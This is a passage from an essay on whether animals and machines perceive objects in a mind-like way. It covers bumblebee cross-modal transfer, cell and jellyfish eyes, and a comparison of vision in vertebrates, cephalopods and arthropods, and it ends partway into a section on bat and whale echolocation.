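Detailed perception is not necessarily unified, however, because an animal could detect redness and squareness without representing any particular thing as both red and square. We could test whether it combines them by rewarding it for choosing red squares and green circles but not red circles or green squares. Neither colour nor shape alone predicts the reward, so the animal has to learn how they go together. It could still pass by memorising four pictures, so a better experiment would also vary the size and position of the shapes.

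There is some evidence that bumblebees handle their senses partly separately. In *Modality-specific attention in foraging bumblebees*, Nityananda and Chittka (2015) had bees choose the more rewarding flowers while avoiding robotic "spiders". The bees could not do both when both tasks relied on sight, but they managed when smell marked the rewarding flowers and sight marked the spiders, which suggests that each sense has some attention of its own. This weakens the claim that bees perceive a single scene but doesn't refute it, because people also divide attention more easily between sight and hearing than within sight.

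### Recognising by touch what one has only seen

In 1688 the Irish philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind, who knew shapes by touch, would recognise them by sight after gaining vision. Scientific American's *Bumblebees Solve a 17th-Century Psychological Puzzle* describes a modern test with children who gained their sight through cataract surgery. They did not immediately recognise by sight the objects they knew by touch, but they quickly learned to.

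Cross-modal transfer, in which an animal learns about an object through one sense and recognises it through another, is stronger evidence of mind-like perception than most feats of visual recognition. A bee can tell flowers apart, and even human faces, with simple detectors for features such as brightness and the angle of edges. If it only learned to link the output of those detectors to a reward, that learning would not help it in the dark, where its antennae and legs provide completely different signals. To recognise the object by touch, it must have learned something about it that both senses can use.

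Cwyn Solvi, Selene Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Lars Chittka tried this with 44 bumblebees (BBC Science Focus, *When bees can’t see, the humble bumble can make do with a fumble*). They used cubes and spheres, with sugar water in one shape and bitter quinine solution in the other. Some bees learned in the light, where a transparent cover stopped them from touching the shapes, and then took the test by touch in total darkness. Others learned by touch in the dark and took the test in the light, where they could see the shapes but not touch them. Both groups spent more time at the shape that had held sugar water.

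The bees could not have been following a scent, because the team cleaned the shapes and the testing area after training. Cosmos' *Bees are even smarter than we thought* describes a further control, in which bees trained in the dark without being able to touch the shapes. These bees later showed no preference in the light, so the others must have learned by touch. Primates, rats, dolphins and electric fish have also passed cross-modal tests, but bees do so with fewer than a million neurons.

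It is less clear what the bees transferred. Ludwig Huber, a zoologist whom Scientific American consulted, suggested that they might have carried over a single feature, such as roundness or sharp edges, without representing a whole object. Solvi similarly told Nemo, in *Like Humans, Bumblebees Can Recognize Objects Through Touch*, that the bees may only have distinguished a flat surface from a curved one. The philosopher Jonathan Birch added that they could already have learned in the nest how straight edges and curves look and feel. Birch's point matters for Molyneux's question, which is about whether the link between sight and touch is innate, but it matters little here, because a learned link would also count. Huber's objection is more serious, and experimenters could test it with several objects that have the same kinds of surface in different arrangements.

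Transfer in bees also has limits. *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns* reports that bees which had learned an arrangement of scents, such as a circle or a cross, later preferred the same arrangement when they could see it. According to *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees*, bees could learn both visual and temperature patterns but did not transfer what they learned between the two in either direction. One researcher who reanalysed the cube-and-sphere data found that the bees' preference was weaker when they had to switch senses. Solvi described the senses as coming together in "some sort of unified representation", but the results fit a few links between particular senses about as well.

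### An eye inside a single cell

Warnowiids are single-celled marine plankton that hunt other cells. Each has an eye-like structure called an ocelloid, about 25 micrometres long and 15 wide according to *Some Insights into the Inventiveness of Dinoflagellates*. Powell and Mariscal had ocelloids in mind when they listed single-celled organisms among those with camera-like eyes. In *Eye-like ocelloids are built from different endosymbiotically acquired components*, Gavelis, Hayakawa and colleagues identify parts that correspond to a cornea, lens, iris and retina. Ocelloids look so much like animal eyes that early observers thought the cell had swallowed one. The cell makes the cornea from mitochondria, which normally supply energy, and the retina from a plastid, the type of structure that carries out photosynthesis in plants. When the cell divides, it takes the cornea and lens apart, and each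 daughter cell builds new ones.

The ocelloid is one of the best examples of different materials arranged in the same way, but a very weak example of mind-like perception, because we know almost nothing about what the cell does with it. UBC Science's *Single-celled predator evolves tiny, human-like 'eye'* (2015) says only that it possibly helps the cell to see its prey. *Evolution of complex organelles in ocelloid-bearing dinoflagellates* points out that warnowiids are rare and that nobody has grown them in a laboratory, which rules out most experiments. A lens concentrates light whether or not anything uses an image, and the cell may need only the direction of a bright or dark spot. Nobody has shown that the cell recognises an object as the same object from a different distance, so the similar anatomy is little evidence of similar function.

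### Box jellyfish

We know much more about the box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora*, which lives among mangrove roots in the Caribbean. It has 24 eyes, in four clusters of six, and two of the eyes in each cluster have lenses. *Ocular and Extraocular Expression of Opsins in the Rhopalium of Tripedalia cystophora* estimates that about one thousand neurons analyse the images. The animal has no central brain. Each quarter of its body has its own processing centre, and a nerve ring connects the four centres, as *Setting the Pace* explains.

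The jellyfish hunts small crustaceans that gather in shafts of light between the roots. Its outer skin is one cell thick, so collisions are dangerous, and it avoids them by sight. According to *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation*, when an obstacle appears ahead, the jellyfish pulses faster, delays the contraction on the side facing the obstacle and opens the muscular rim of its bell on that side, so that the next pulse pushes it away. It also navigates by landmarks above the water.

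This is clearly more than sensing the direction of light, but the experiments in *Velarium control and visual steering in box jellyfish* and the work leading up to them suggest a simpler account than object perception. The jellyfish makes the same steering movement when researchers darken one quarter of its surroundings, even with no root there. A rule like "turn away from the dark side" would keep it off the roots without it representing a root as an object with a size and a distance. To credit it with more, we would need to see it respond differently to a thin root nearby and a thick one farther away when both take up the same angle in its view.

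The jellyfish does have a kind of constancy. When its bell tilts, a weight on a flexible stalk keeps each eye cluster in the same orientation to gravity, so the upper lens eyes still point upwards. This shows that an animal can hold one thing steady with a simple mechanism.

The jellyfish could in principle have mind-like perception without a brain, because its four linked centres could support a single scene. If tests showed that they did, it would be a striking case of multiple realisation. But so far its behaviour is consistent with a good image that controls a few responses.

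### A camera with an object detector

An object detector is a program that draws a box round each cup or car in a picture and labels it. This resembles perceiving objects and goes well beyond anything shown in a jellyfish, but the width of the box corresponds to the angle *θ*, not the size *S*. A toy car near the lens and a real one down the road can fill identical boxes, and the label "car" fits both.

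Engineers can supply what is missing one piece at a time. A depth sensor provides *D*, so the program can calculate size. Tracking software can treat a car that passes behind a lorry as the same car when it comes out. Machines can also do cross-modal transfer. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Cross-Modal Object Recognition* (2020) describes a robot that observes objects with a camera and later recognises them by touch alone, without having touched them before. The method includes finding a common representation for sight and touch.

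This casts doubt on one of Chittka's remarks. In Queen Mary University of London's *Bumblebees can experience an object using one sense and later recognise it*, Chittka notes that a smartphone can recognise a face without any awareness, and says that the bee experiment reveals something "wholly different from a machine". The robot paper appeared a few weeks before the bee study. Either cross-modal transfer doesn't distinguish bees from machines, or the robot has some of what the bees have. Either way, the test measures what a system can do with information about objects, and other evidence is needed to tell whether the system is aware.

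An object detector on a fixed camera still lacks one part of Powell's Umwelt, since none of the objects matter to it. Burge similarly ties perception to things whole animals do, such as eating, fleeing and finding mates. A robot that had to find its own charger and avoid stairs would come closer. Whether objects can matter to any machine without a living body is a broader question that cannot be answered from this one example.

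### Whether seeing further favours planning

An animal that can perceive a scene well beyond its body has more time to act. MacIver argued that this is why planning evolved on land. Light loses 63 per cent of its intensity over some tens of metres in perfectly clear water, a few metres in coastal water and about 100 km in air. A fish therefore sees somewhat like a driver in fog, and gains little from comparing routes through space it can't see.

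The other senses that can provide a scene have shorter ranges on land or in water. Dolphins can detect prey by echolocation at up to about 100 metres and bats at a few metres, while electric fish detect prey-sized objects at less than a body length. The returning signal weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the power. Vision doesn't require the animal to emit this energy because the sun supplies it.

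Planning depends on how far an animal can sense relative to how fast it moves. A bat that flies at 5 metres a second and detects an insect 3 metres ahead has about 0.6 seconds before it reaches it. That is enough time to adjust its course, but hardly enough to weigh up several routes using its echoes alone. Clutter also matters. In later computer simulations that MacIver worked on, prey that planned ahead survived more often than prey that acted from habit, and the advantage was greatest in moderately cluttered surroundings, which offered both places to hide and a view of how to reach them.

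Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel have since built a theory of conscious vision on the same difference between water and land. Allen objects in *Fish see further than you might think* that what matters to fish is further away than the theory assumes, far enough for slower processing to be useful. Browning and Veit (2026) also point to the senses of aquatic animals, and suggest that slow decision-making began before animals moved onto land. In their reply, *Looking ahead*, Fleming and Michel discuss aquatic animals but maintain that the range of a sense strongly limits theories of what conscious vision is for.

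MacIver's argument gives a plausible reason why planning would be more useful on land, but it does not show that planning could not be useful in water. Octopuses and cuttlefish are a better test of this than dolphins because their ancestors never left the sea. Dolphins descend from land animals and may have inherited the ability to plan from them.

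## Vision in vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods

According to The Transmitter's *Cephalopods, vision's next frontier*, only three groups of animals regularly use sight to detect objects: vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. All three are subject to the same laws of optics and share many visual needs. We have to compare their visual systems level by level, because similarity at one level doesn't guarantee similarity at the next. An octopus's eye looks very much like a fish's, for example, but its receptor cells work more like a fly's.

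### Camera eyes and compound eyes

A camera eye has a single lens that projects an image onto a concave sheet of receptor cells, the retina. Vertebrates and cephalopods have eyes of this kind. Most arthropods have compound eyes, in which many small lenses cover a convex surface and each points in a slightly different direction. In a fly, each lens focuses light onto eight receptor cells, as *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* explains. (Jumping spiders are arthropods with camera eyes.)

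Mallatt and Feinberg (2021) note in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* that a compound eye has a wider field of view than a camera eye and is better for detecting movement, but is less sharp. It is less sharp because its lenses are small. Light spreads out when it passes through a small opening, so a lens of width *d* blurs each point over an angle of about *λ*/*d* radians, where *λ* is the wavelength. Green light has a wavelength of about 0.0005 mm. A honeybee's lenses are about 0.025 mm wide, which gives a blur of about 1.1 degrees. A human pupil 2 mm wide gives a blur of about a seventieth of a degree.

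A compound eye that could resolve a sixtieth of a degree, roughly the limit of human eyesight, would need lenses about 1.7 mm wide, with neighbouring lenses pointing a sixtieth of a degree apart. If it were equally sharp in every direction, its radius would be about 6 metres.

### Ball lenses in fish and octopuses

On land, the cornea does most of the focusing, because light bends sharply when it passes from air into the eye. Under water, light hardly bends at the cornea, because the cornea and water have nearly the same refractive index (a measure of how much a material slows light, and therefore how much light bends on entering it). Fish and octopuses rely instead on the lens, which is spherical in both.

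A ball of uniform material would be a poor lens. If its radius is *r* and its refractive index is *m* times that of water, its focal length, measured from the centre, is:

*f* = *rm* / 2(*m* − 1)

Water has a refractive index of about 1.33, and the densest lens protein reaches about 1.52, so their ratio *m* is about 1.14 and the focal length *f* is about 4*r*. Rays through the edge of the ball would also bend too much and focus too close to the lens, a fault called spherical aberration.

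Fish and octopus lenses are densest at the centre and become gradually less dense towards the surface. Light therefore bends continuously inside them, which shortens the focal length, and the weaker outer layers bring rays near the edge to the same focus. The focal length is about 2.5 times the lens's radius, a ratio that Ludwig Matthiessen found in fish in the 1880s and that is nearly the same in octopuses. A lens with a radius of 1 mm focuses at about 2.5 mm, where a uniform one would focus at 4 mm, so the eye can be smaller and the image is about two and a half times as bright. A uniform lens would need a refractive index of about 1.66 to match this focal length, which is higher than proteins can provide.

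Vertebrates and cephalopods build their lenses from different proteins. Some of the main proteins in vertebrate lenses are related to ones that protect cells from heat. According to *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, cells at the edge of the squid retina produce the lens from two families of proteins that evolved from enzymes. One of these families is found only in cephalopods, and the bobtail squid has 193 copies of its genes in two regions of the genome.

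### How long an eye might take to evolve

In 1994 the Swedish biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how many generations a camera eye would need to evolve. In their model, a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one sinks into a cup, the cup's opening narrows, and a lens gradually forms in the opening. Every change has to sharpen the image. If each step alters one measurement, such as a length or the density of the lens, by 1 per cent, the whole sequence takes 1,829 steps. This is equivalent to multiplying a single measurement by 1.01 until it is about 80 million times its original size.

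To convert this into generations, Nilsson and Pelger assumed weak selection:

- Half of the variation in each trait is heritable.
- Individuals typically differ from the average by 1 per cent.
- The intensity of selection is 0.01.

Multiplying 0.5 by 0.01 by 0.01 gives a change of 0.005 per cent per generation. At that rate the sequence takes about 364,000 generations, or less than half a million years for an animal that breeds every year. The time since the Cambrian is more than a thousand times longer.

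*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work, though often called a simulation, was a theoretical model and did not involve a virtual population evolving eyes. The model assumes that useful variation is always available, and it covers only the shape and density of the eye's parts, leaving out the nerve cells that would use the image. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a web version that lets users vary the assumptions, and its preliminary results support the original estimate. The estimate does show that the optics need not have taken long to evolve, so it's not surprising that they evolved repeatedly.

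### Two kinds of receptor cell

Receptor cells turn light into electrical signals. In all three groups they do this with an opsin, a protein that holds a small light-absorbing molecule derived from vitamin A. Light changes the shape of this molecule, and the opsin then activates a G protein, one of a family of proteins that pass on signals inside cells. After that, the chemistry differs:

- **Vertebrate rods and cones:** the G protein (transducin) activates an enzyme that breaks down a molecule called cGMP. Channels that cGMP had been holding open now close, and the voltage inside the cell falls.
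- **Fly receptors:** the G protein (Gq) activates a different enzyme, phospholipase C, which splits a fat in the cell membrane. Channels open, calcium flows in, and the voltage inside the cell rises.

*De Novo Adult Transcriptomes of Two European Brittle Stars* describes how vertebrate photoreceptors convert light into a signal, and *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* describes how the fly's do. In the dark, a vertebrate rod steadily releases its transmitter (the chemical that carries a signal to the next cell). Light reduces this release in the rod but increases it in the fly's receptor. The fly's receptor responds to light by splitting a fat in its membrane, which also moves the membrane and briefly shifts the direction in which the receptor points.

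Vertebrate and fly photoreceptors also differ in shape. Both need a large area of membrane to hold enough opsin. Vertebrate rods and cones, called ciliary receptors, get it by enlarging a cilium, a hair-like projection from the cell. Fly photoreceptors, called rhabdomeric receptors, get it from thousands of tiny finger-like projections called microvilli.

Squid and octopuses have rhabdomeric receptors, and the squid's contain the same G protein and enzyme as the fly's. But according to the bobtail squid atlas, the squid's receptors use glutamate as their transmitter, as vertebrate receptors do, whereas fly receptors use histamine. A squid therefore combines vertebrate-like optics and a vertebrate-like transmitter with fly-like receptor chemistry. Its microvilli line up at regular angles, so it can detect polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. Octopuses can too, though they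 are probably colour-blind.

The difference between the two receptor types is much older than any of these eyes. The common ancestor of all bilaterians probably had both, and *Genomics Sheds New Light on the Ancestral Bilaterian Opsin Repertoire* traces them further back, to the ancestor that bilaterians share with jellyfish. Humans still have melanopsin, a relative of the fly's type of opsin, in retinal cells that help set the body clock by daylight, as *The sense of smell, its signalling pathways* describes. The vertebrate and cephalopod eyes may therefore have recruited different members of a pair that both lineages inherited. Not all receptors fit neatly into the two types, however, and *Deep Diversity* calls the division oversimplified.

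### Retinas that face inwards and outwards

The vertebrate retina is back to front, so light has to pass through several layers of nerve cells before it reaches the rods and cones. The fibres that carry the signal to the brain run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which makes a blind spot. The retina has this arrangement because it grows out of the embryo's brain and folds over on itself. Cephalopod receptors point towards the light, and their fibres leave from behind, so cephalopods have no blind spot. Philosophers dispute how much this difference matters.

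The retinas also differ in how much processing they do. A vertebrate retina has five main classes of nerve cell, which process the image before it leaves the eye. The bobtail squid's retina has only four types of cell, two of them receptors. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* describes the octopus's receptors as sending their own fibres straight to the optic lobes, two large parts of the brain behind the eyes. Vertebrate rods and cones connect to the brain only through other cells in the retina.

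The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal noticed a century ago that the outer layers of the squid's optic lobe look like the inner part of a vertebrate retina, and called them the "deep retina". In both, flat layers of cell bodies lie on either side of a dense layer of connections. Many cells in the lobe's outermost layer resemble vertebrate amacrine cells, which form sideways connections between other cells in the retina. The squid atlas adds some molecular support for the comparison, including a chemical signal that runs from the lobe back to the retina.

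But cells that look alike can use different chemicals. Songco-Casey, Coffing and colleagues (2022), in *Cell types and molecular architecture of the Octopus bimaculoides visual system*, measured which genes were active in about 29,000 cells from the optic lobes of two young octopuses and located the main cell types in slices of tissue. Most amacrine cells in a vertebrate retina release GABA or glycine, which inhibit other cells. In the octopus's outermost layer, most cells were equipped to release dopamine. Vertebrates do have a few dopamine-releasing amacrine cells, which use a gene called *dscam* to space out their branches, and a band of the octopus's cells uses a version of the same gene.

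Songco-Casey and colleagues found no significant population of GABA cells in the octopus. In the bobtail squid, 12 of the 22 types of nerve cell in the optic lobe were dopamine cells, and two types probably used GABA. GABA may therefore play a small part in cephalopod vision, or the two species may differ. Inhibition in the octopus must depend largely on something other than GABA. This is possible because the same transmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on the receiving cell's receptor proteins.

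### How two receptors can detect motion

A single receptor cannot distinguish an edge moving left from one moving right, since the light reaching it increases in both cases. A circuit must compare the timing of signals from at least two places to detect direction. Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed such a circuit in the 1950s, after studying how beetles turn to follow moving patterns.

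Suppose receptor A points 2 degrees to the left of receptor B, and both send signals to a cell that multiplies them. A's signal takes 40 milliseconds longer to arrive. A bright edge moving right at 50 degrees per second reaches B 40 milliseconds (2/50 of a second) after A, so the two signals arrive together and their product is large. At other speeds, or in the other direction, they arrive at different times. Times in the table are in milliseconds from when the edge reaches its first receptor.

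| Motion of the edge | A's delayed signal arrives | B's signal arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 50 degrees per second | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Right, 25 degrees per second | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Right, 100 degrees per second | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Left, 50 degrees per second | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Real signals last for a while, so the detector also responds, more weakly, to speeds close to 50 degrees per second. Hassenstein and Reichardt added a mirror-image circuit, in which the delay is on B, and subtracted its output from the first circuit's. The result is positive for motion to the right and negative for motion to the left.

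The design's response to moving stripes depends on how many pass per second, so it can respond in the same way to wide stripes moving fast and narrow stripes moving slowly. Insects that turn to follow moving stripes also confuse the two, which is part of the evidence that they use this kind of circuit.

In the 1960s, Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a related design based on recordings from the rabbit's retina. Their circuit uses the delayed signal to suppress a response. To detect motion to the right, it would delay B's signal and use it to cancel A's. An edge moving left at 50 degrees per second reaches B first, and B's delayed signal arrives just in time to cancel A's. An edge moving right reaches A first, so the cell responds before any inhibition arrives. *Comparisons between the ON- and OFF-edge motion pathways in the Drosophila brain* describes both designs as "delay-and-compare".

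### Motion detection in flies and mice

For decades these were only models, because nobody knew which cells carried them out. *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* credits the breakthrough to genetic methods in fruit flies. Researchers can use these to silence a single type of cell, switch it on, or make it glow when it is active. They can also trace the brain's wiring in electron microscope images of very thin slices. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* traces the wiring of one fruit fly's entire right optic lobe, where fewer than 100 types of cell account for most of the cells and connections.

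Soon after the fly's photoreceptors, the signal splits into an ON pathway for brightening and an OFF pathway for darkening. The ON pathway leads to T4 cells and the OFF pathway to T5 cells. These are the first cells along each pathway that respond differently depending on the direction of motion, and each type has four subtypes, for motion forwards, backwards, up and down.

A T4 cell combines three sets of signals from neighbouring points in the image. *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* explains how the cell can multiply signals. In the dark, cells called Mi9 release glutamate, which inhibits T4 by making its membrane leaky. A bright edge moving in the T4 cell's preferred direction silences Mi9 first, so the leak stops. The edge then activates cells that excite T4 with acetylcholine, and this excitation has a larger effect because less current leaks away. Finally,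 the edge reaches cells that release GABA, which inhibits T4. An edge moving the other way activates the GABA cells first, and their inhibition weakens the response to the excitation that follows. The fly therefore uses versions of both Hassenstein and Reichardt's method and Barlow and Levick's in the same cell.

*The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for ‘ON’ motion detection* (Takemura, Nern and colleagues, 2017) maps the inputs to T4 and reports connections that could support either method. Researchers also had to record the cells' activity to learn when each signal arrives and what it does.

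In the mouse, motion detection begins in the retina. Bipolar cells receive signals directly from the photoreceptors and split them into ON and OFF pathways. They pass these signals to starburst amacrine cells, whose branches radiate from the cell's centre. Each branch responds most strongly to motion away from the centre and releases GABA onto ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain.

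In 2011 Kevin Briggman, Moritz Helmstaedter and Winfried Denk combined recordings with a wiring map of the same piece of mouse retina. They found that a ganglion cell receives most of its starburst connections from branches that point opposite to its preferred direction. Motion in that opposite direction therefore activates the branches that inhibit the cell, much as Barlow and Levick had proposed. In 2014 Jinseop Kim and colleagues mapped the bipolar cells' connections to the starburst cells. Slower bipolar types connect near the centre of a starburst cell and faster types further out, so an outward-moving edge would make their signals coincide, as in Hassenstein and Reichardt's design. Later experiments have given conflicting results about how much this difference in speed contributes.

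Both animals separate brightening from darkening, delay one signal relative to another, inhibit responses to motion in the wrong direction, and have cells tuned to four main directions. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* calls the separate ON and OFF pathways a "striking parallel" with the vertebrate retina.

The cells and chemicals are much less alike. Glutamate inhibits the fly's T4 cells but excites the mouse's starburst cells. Acetylcholine provides the main excitation for T4, whereas in the mouse the starburst cells release it along with GABA. Direction selectivity first appears in whole T4 and T5 cells in the fly, but in separate branches of a single starburst cell in the mouse. The fly also keeps ON and OFF signals apart until after it has detected direction, while many of the mouse's direction-selective ganglion cells respond to both bright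 and dark edges.

Flies and mice might share these steps because they inherited them. According to the squid atlas, the similarities have led some biologists to propose a common ancestral circuit. Yoshimatsu and Baden (2024), in *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity*, speculate that motion circuits go back to the earliest vertebrate eyes, which had to steady a swimming animal. However, they discuss a zebrafish study that found starburst cells and a second pair of similar cells, neither of which seems strongly selective for motion. If starburst cells became selective for motion only in the line leading to mammals, the mouse's circuit was not simply inherited from an ancestor it shares with flies. But zebrafish might equally have lost the ability, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

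### Recordings from the octopus brain

Until recently, nobody knew whether the octopus's optic lobe did anything similar. Researchers had recorded from octopus receptors in the 1960s and 1970s, but the cells in the lobe are so small and tightly packed that researchers could not separate one cell's signal from the surrounding noise.

In *Functional organization of visual responses in the octopus optic lobe*, Pungor, Allen and colleagues report the first direct recordings of visual responses in that part of the brain. They kept an eye, with the brain still attached, in cold salt water and injected a dye that glows when calcium enters active nerve cells. A microscope recorded the lobe's glow while the eye faced a small screen showing flashing squares, moving dots and sweeping bars.

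The Transmitter describes three main results. Some cells responded to increases in light and others to decreases, as in flies and mice. Cells that responded to neighbouring parts of the scene lay next to each other, so the lobe contained a map of the visual field. Responses also changed with depth. Most cells that responded to decreases were in the deeper layers, and the cells there that responded to increases responded more strongly to small stimuli. This suggests that the lobe processes the image in stages and does not simply relay it.

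The experiments reveal less about individual cells, because the dye filled many cells at once and the early analyses covered groups of cells. The team has since improved the method enough to analyse single cells, but when the article appeared it was not yet known whether any of them respond selectively to the direction of motion, the orientation of an edge or the angle of polarisation. In June 2026 the University of Oregon's *What the alien brain of an octopus teaches us* (2026) stated only that the octopus may use some of the same image-processing algorithms as we do. So the comparison of motion circuits in flies and mice cannot yet include cephalopods. Experiments on an eye and brain removed from the animal also cannot show how the signals change when a living octopus hunts or hides.

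### Further into the brain

In mammals, signals from the retina pass through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, to the visual cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells in the first area of the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and researchers later found cells in further areas that respond to textures, shapes and faces. The fly's optic lobe has four main stages, each with the same map of the visual field. The octopus's two optic lobes make up about two-thirds of its central brain and send signals to regions for learning, memory and movement.

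The cuttlefish's optic lobe has columns of cells running inwards from its surface, which *Neural Organization of the Optic Lobe Changes Steadily* compares with those in the mammalian visual cortex and the insect optic lobe. Its wiring is more like an insect's than a mammal's. Most fibres from each eye go to the same side of the brain in cephalopods and insects, and to the opposite side in most vertebrates. The lens inverts the image, but cephalopod fibres also cross over from top to bottom behind the eye, which turns the image the right way up again in the brain.

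The octopus's visual system differs from those of vertebrates and arthropods in how it grows. About 31 per cent of the nerve cells that Songco-Casey and colleagues sampled were immature, because an octopus keeps adding cells to its brain as it grows and may increase its mass about tenfold every two months. Fish add new cells at the edges of their visual system, but the octopus adds them throughout the optic lobe, where they must join a visual map that is already in use.

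The table sets out the comparison at each level.

| Level | What is shared | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Optics | Lenses and many receptors facing different directions. Fish and octopuses both have graded ball lenses with a focal length of about 2.5 radii. | One lens and a concave retina in vertebrates and cephalopods; many lenses and a convex surface in most arthropods. Lens proteins vary. |
| Receptor cells | Opsin, a light-absorbing molecule and a G protein. | Light lowers the voltage in vertebrate rods and cones, and raises it in fly and cephalopod receptors. The transmitter is glutamate in vertebrates and squid, histamine in flies. |
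| Retina | A sheet of receptors that preserves the layout of the image. | Vertebrate retinas face inwards and process the image; cephalopod retinas face outwards and leave most processing to the brain. |
| First circuits | Separate responses to brightening and darkening. | Vertebrate amacrine cells mostly release GABA or glycine; the octopus's amacrine-like cells mostly release dopamine. |
| Motion detection | Flies and mice both use delays and inhibition, and have cells for four main directions. | Different cells and transmitters. The octopus's circuit is unknown. |
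| Brain | Maps of the visual field and processing in stages. | Thalamus and cortex in mammals; optic lobes in flies and cephalopods. Most fibres cross to the other side in vertebrates, but not in cephalopods or insects. |

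## Echolocation in bats and toothed whales

Most bats echolocate in air, and toothed whales (dolphins, porpoises, sperm whales and their relatives) echolocate in water. Both groups inherited the mammalian inner ear, including the protein prestin, but they make their calls with different organs, and sound behaves differently in water than in air.

### How an echo gives a location

An echo's delay gives the distance of whatever reflected it. If sound travels at speed *c* and the echo returns after time *t*, the distance is:

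*D* = *ct*/2

An echo's delay is twice the distance to the target divided by the speed of sound, because the sound travels out and back. In air, where sound travels at about 340 metres a second, the echo from a target 1.7 m away returns after 10 milliseconds. In water, where sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second, it returns after about 2.3 milliseconds.

The speed of sound also affects how much an echo can reveal:

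| | Air | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of an echo from 1.7 m | 10 ms | 2.3 ms |
| Error in distance if the animal misjudges the delay by 0.1 ms | 1.7 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Wavelength at 100 kHz | 3.4 mm | 15 mm |

Sound travels more than four times as fast in water as in air, so a dolphin has to time echoes that much more precisely than a bat to judge distance equally well. Its sound waves are also longer than a bat's at any given pitch, and objects much smaller than a wavelength return only weak echoes.

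Bats and toothed whales find the direction of an echo by comparing the sound at their two ears. An echo from the left is louder in the left ear, and *Representation of three-dimensional space in the auditory cortex of the echolocating bat* describes neurons that respond to this difference. A dolphin's clicks also help it find direction because they leave its head in a beam only about 10 degrees wide, so most strong echoes come from roughly where it is pointing.

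Shape and texture are harder to work out. When two surfaces at slightly different depths reflect the same call, their echoes overlap, strengthening each other at some frequencies and cancelling at others. If the second echo lags by a time *τ*, the strong frequencies are 1/*τ* apart. In air, a depth difference of 1 cm produces a lag of about 59 microseconds, so the strong frequencies are about 17 kHz apart. A bat whose call covers 45 to 100 kHz would hear about three of them. A rough surface reflects from many depths at once and produces a more irregular pattern.

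In water, the same two surfaces would put the peaks 75 kHz apart, so a dolphin's click might contain only one. But under water, sound also enters many solid objects and reflects off their insides. Researchers have tested dolphins on hollow aluminium cylinders whose walls differ in thickness by as little as 0.2 mm. Harley and DeLong report in *Echoic Object Recognition by the Bottlenose Dolphin* that people who heard echoes from the same cylinders, slowed down 167 times, did about as well as the dolphins in most comparisons. The listeners relied on pitch and duration, so the human ear can pick up these differences once the echoes are low enough in pitch to hear.

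### Calls and ears

Most echolocating bats call with the larynx, as humans do when they speak. Toothed whales push air past structures in the nasal passages called phonic lips, and a fatty organ in the forehead, the melon, directs the sound forwards. Flem, Berns and colleagues (2025) note in *Lateralized cerebellar connectivity differentiates auditory pathways in echolocating and non-echolocating whales* that dolphins and belugas have two sets of phonic lips and use the right set for echolocation and the left for social sounds. Baleen whales, which don't echolocate, still make sounds with the larynx.

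Many bats make calls that sweep down through a range of frequencies and last up to a few milliseconds, while a dolphin's click lasts 40 to 70 microseconds. A 3-millisecond call is about a metre long in air, so the echo from an object less than half a metre away starts to return before the call has ended. Bats reduce this overlap by shortening their calls as they approach an object.

A sweep lets a bat time each frequency separately, comparing when it left with when it came back. Bats may not all do this in the same way. Grinnell (2026), in *Reflections on the neural processing of echoes for distance information*, reviews experiments on the lesser bulldog bat, which needs a short steady tone before the sweep to measure the delay. The big brown bat needs only the sweep.

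A bat's large, mobile outer ears collect the returning sound. Toothed whales have no outer ears, and sound reaches their middle and inner ears mainly through fat in the lower jaw.

Despite these differences, bats and toothed whales hunt similarly. *Ultrasonic predator–prey interactions in water* notes that both use the same range of frequencies and hunt in the same three phases: search, approach, and a final buzz of very rapid calls just before the catch. Their hunting behaviour is therefore more alike than the organs that produce and receive the sound.

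### Neurons that respond to a delay

Some neurons in a bat's brain respond strongly only when an echo follows a call by a particular interval. A neuron could do this much as a motion detector does. If the signal from the call takes 10 milliseconds longer to reach the neuron than the signal from the echo, the two will arrive together when the target is 1.7 m away.

Beetz, Kössl and Hechavarría (2026), in *First come, first served*, recorded from 76 small groups of neurons in the auditory cortex of nine anaesthetised bats. They played the bats a sequence of calls and echoes recorded while a bat swung on a pendulum past a papier-mâché rock and towards a wooden plate and an acrylic wall. Neuron groups near the front of the cortex tended to prefer short delays between call and echo, and those further back preferred longer ones. About 40 per cent of the groups responded best to delays of 4 to 7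 milliseconds, which correspond to distances of about 0.7 to 1.2 m.

When one call produced several echoes, most groups of neurons responded mainly to the first, even if a later echo was louder. Much of the cortex therefore seems to process only the nearest object, which is some evidence against the idea that a bat perceives a whole scene at once. But a bat might still build up a scene over many calls, and the bats tested were anaesthetised and listening to recordings, so they could not direct their attention.

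Kothari, Wohlgemuth and Moss (2018), in *Dynamic representation of 3D auditory space in the midbrain*, recorded wirelessly from the superior colliculus of two big brown bats as they flew around obstacles. This part of the midbrain helps animals turn towards things. The researchers calculated when each echo would reach the bat, using its position, the direction of its head and the layout of the room. Of 67 sensory neurons, 46 responded best to echoes from a particular region of space. Their preferred delays between call and echo ranged from 4 to 12 milliseconds, which corresponds to obstacles about 70 to 200 cm away.

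When the bats produced calls in clusters, as bats sometimes do to inspect something closely, the neurons became more selective and shifted their preference to nearer distances. Earlier experiments had mostly used artificial echoes, so these recordings are better evidence that the neurons represent the distance of real objects, though they come from only two animals.

### What is missing for whales

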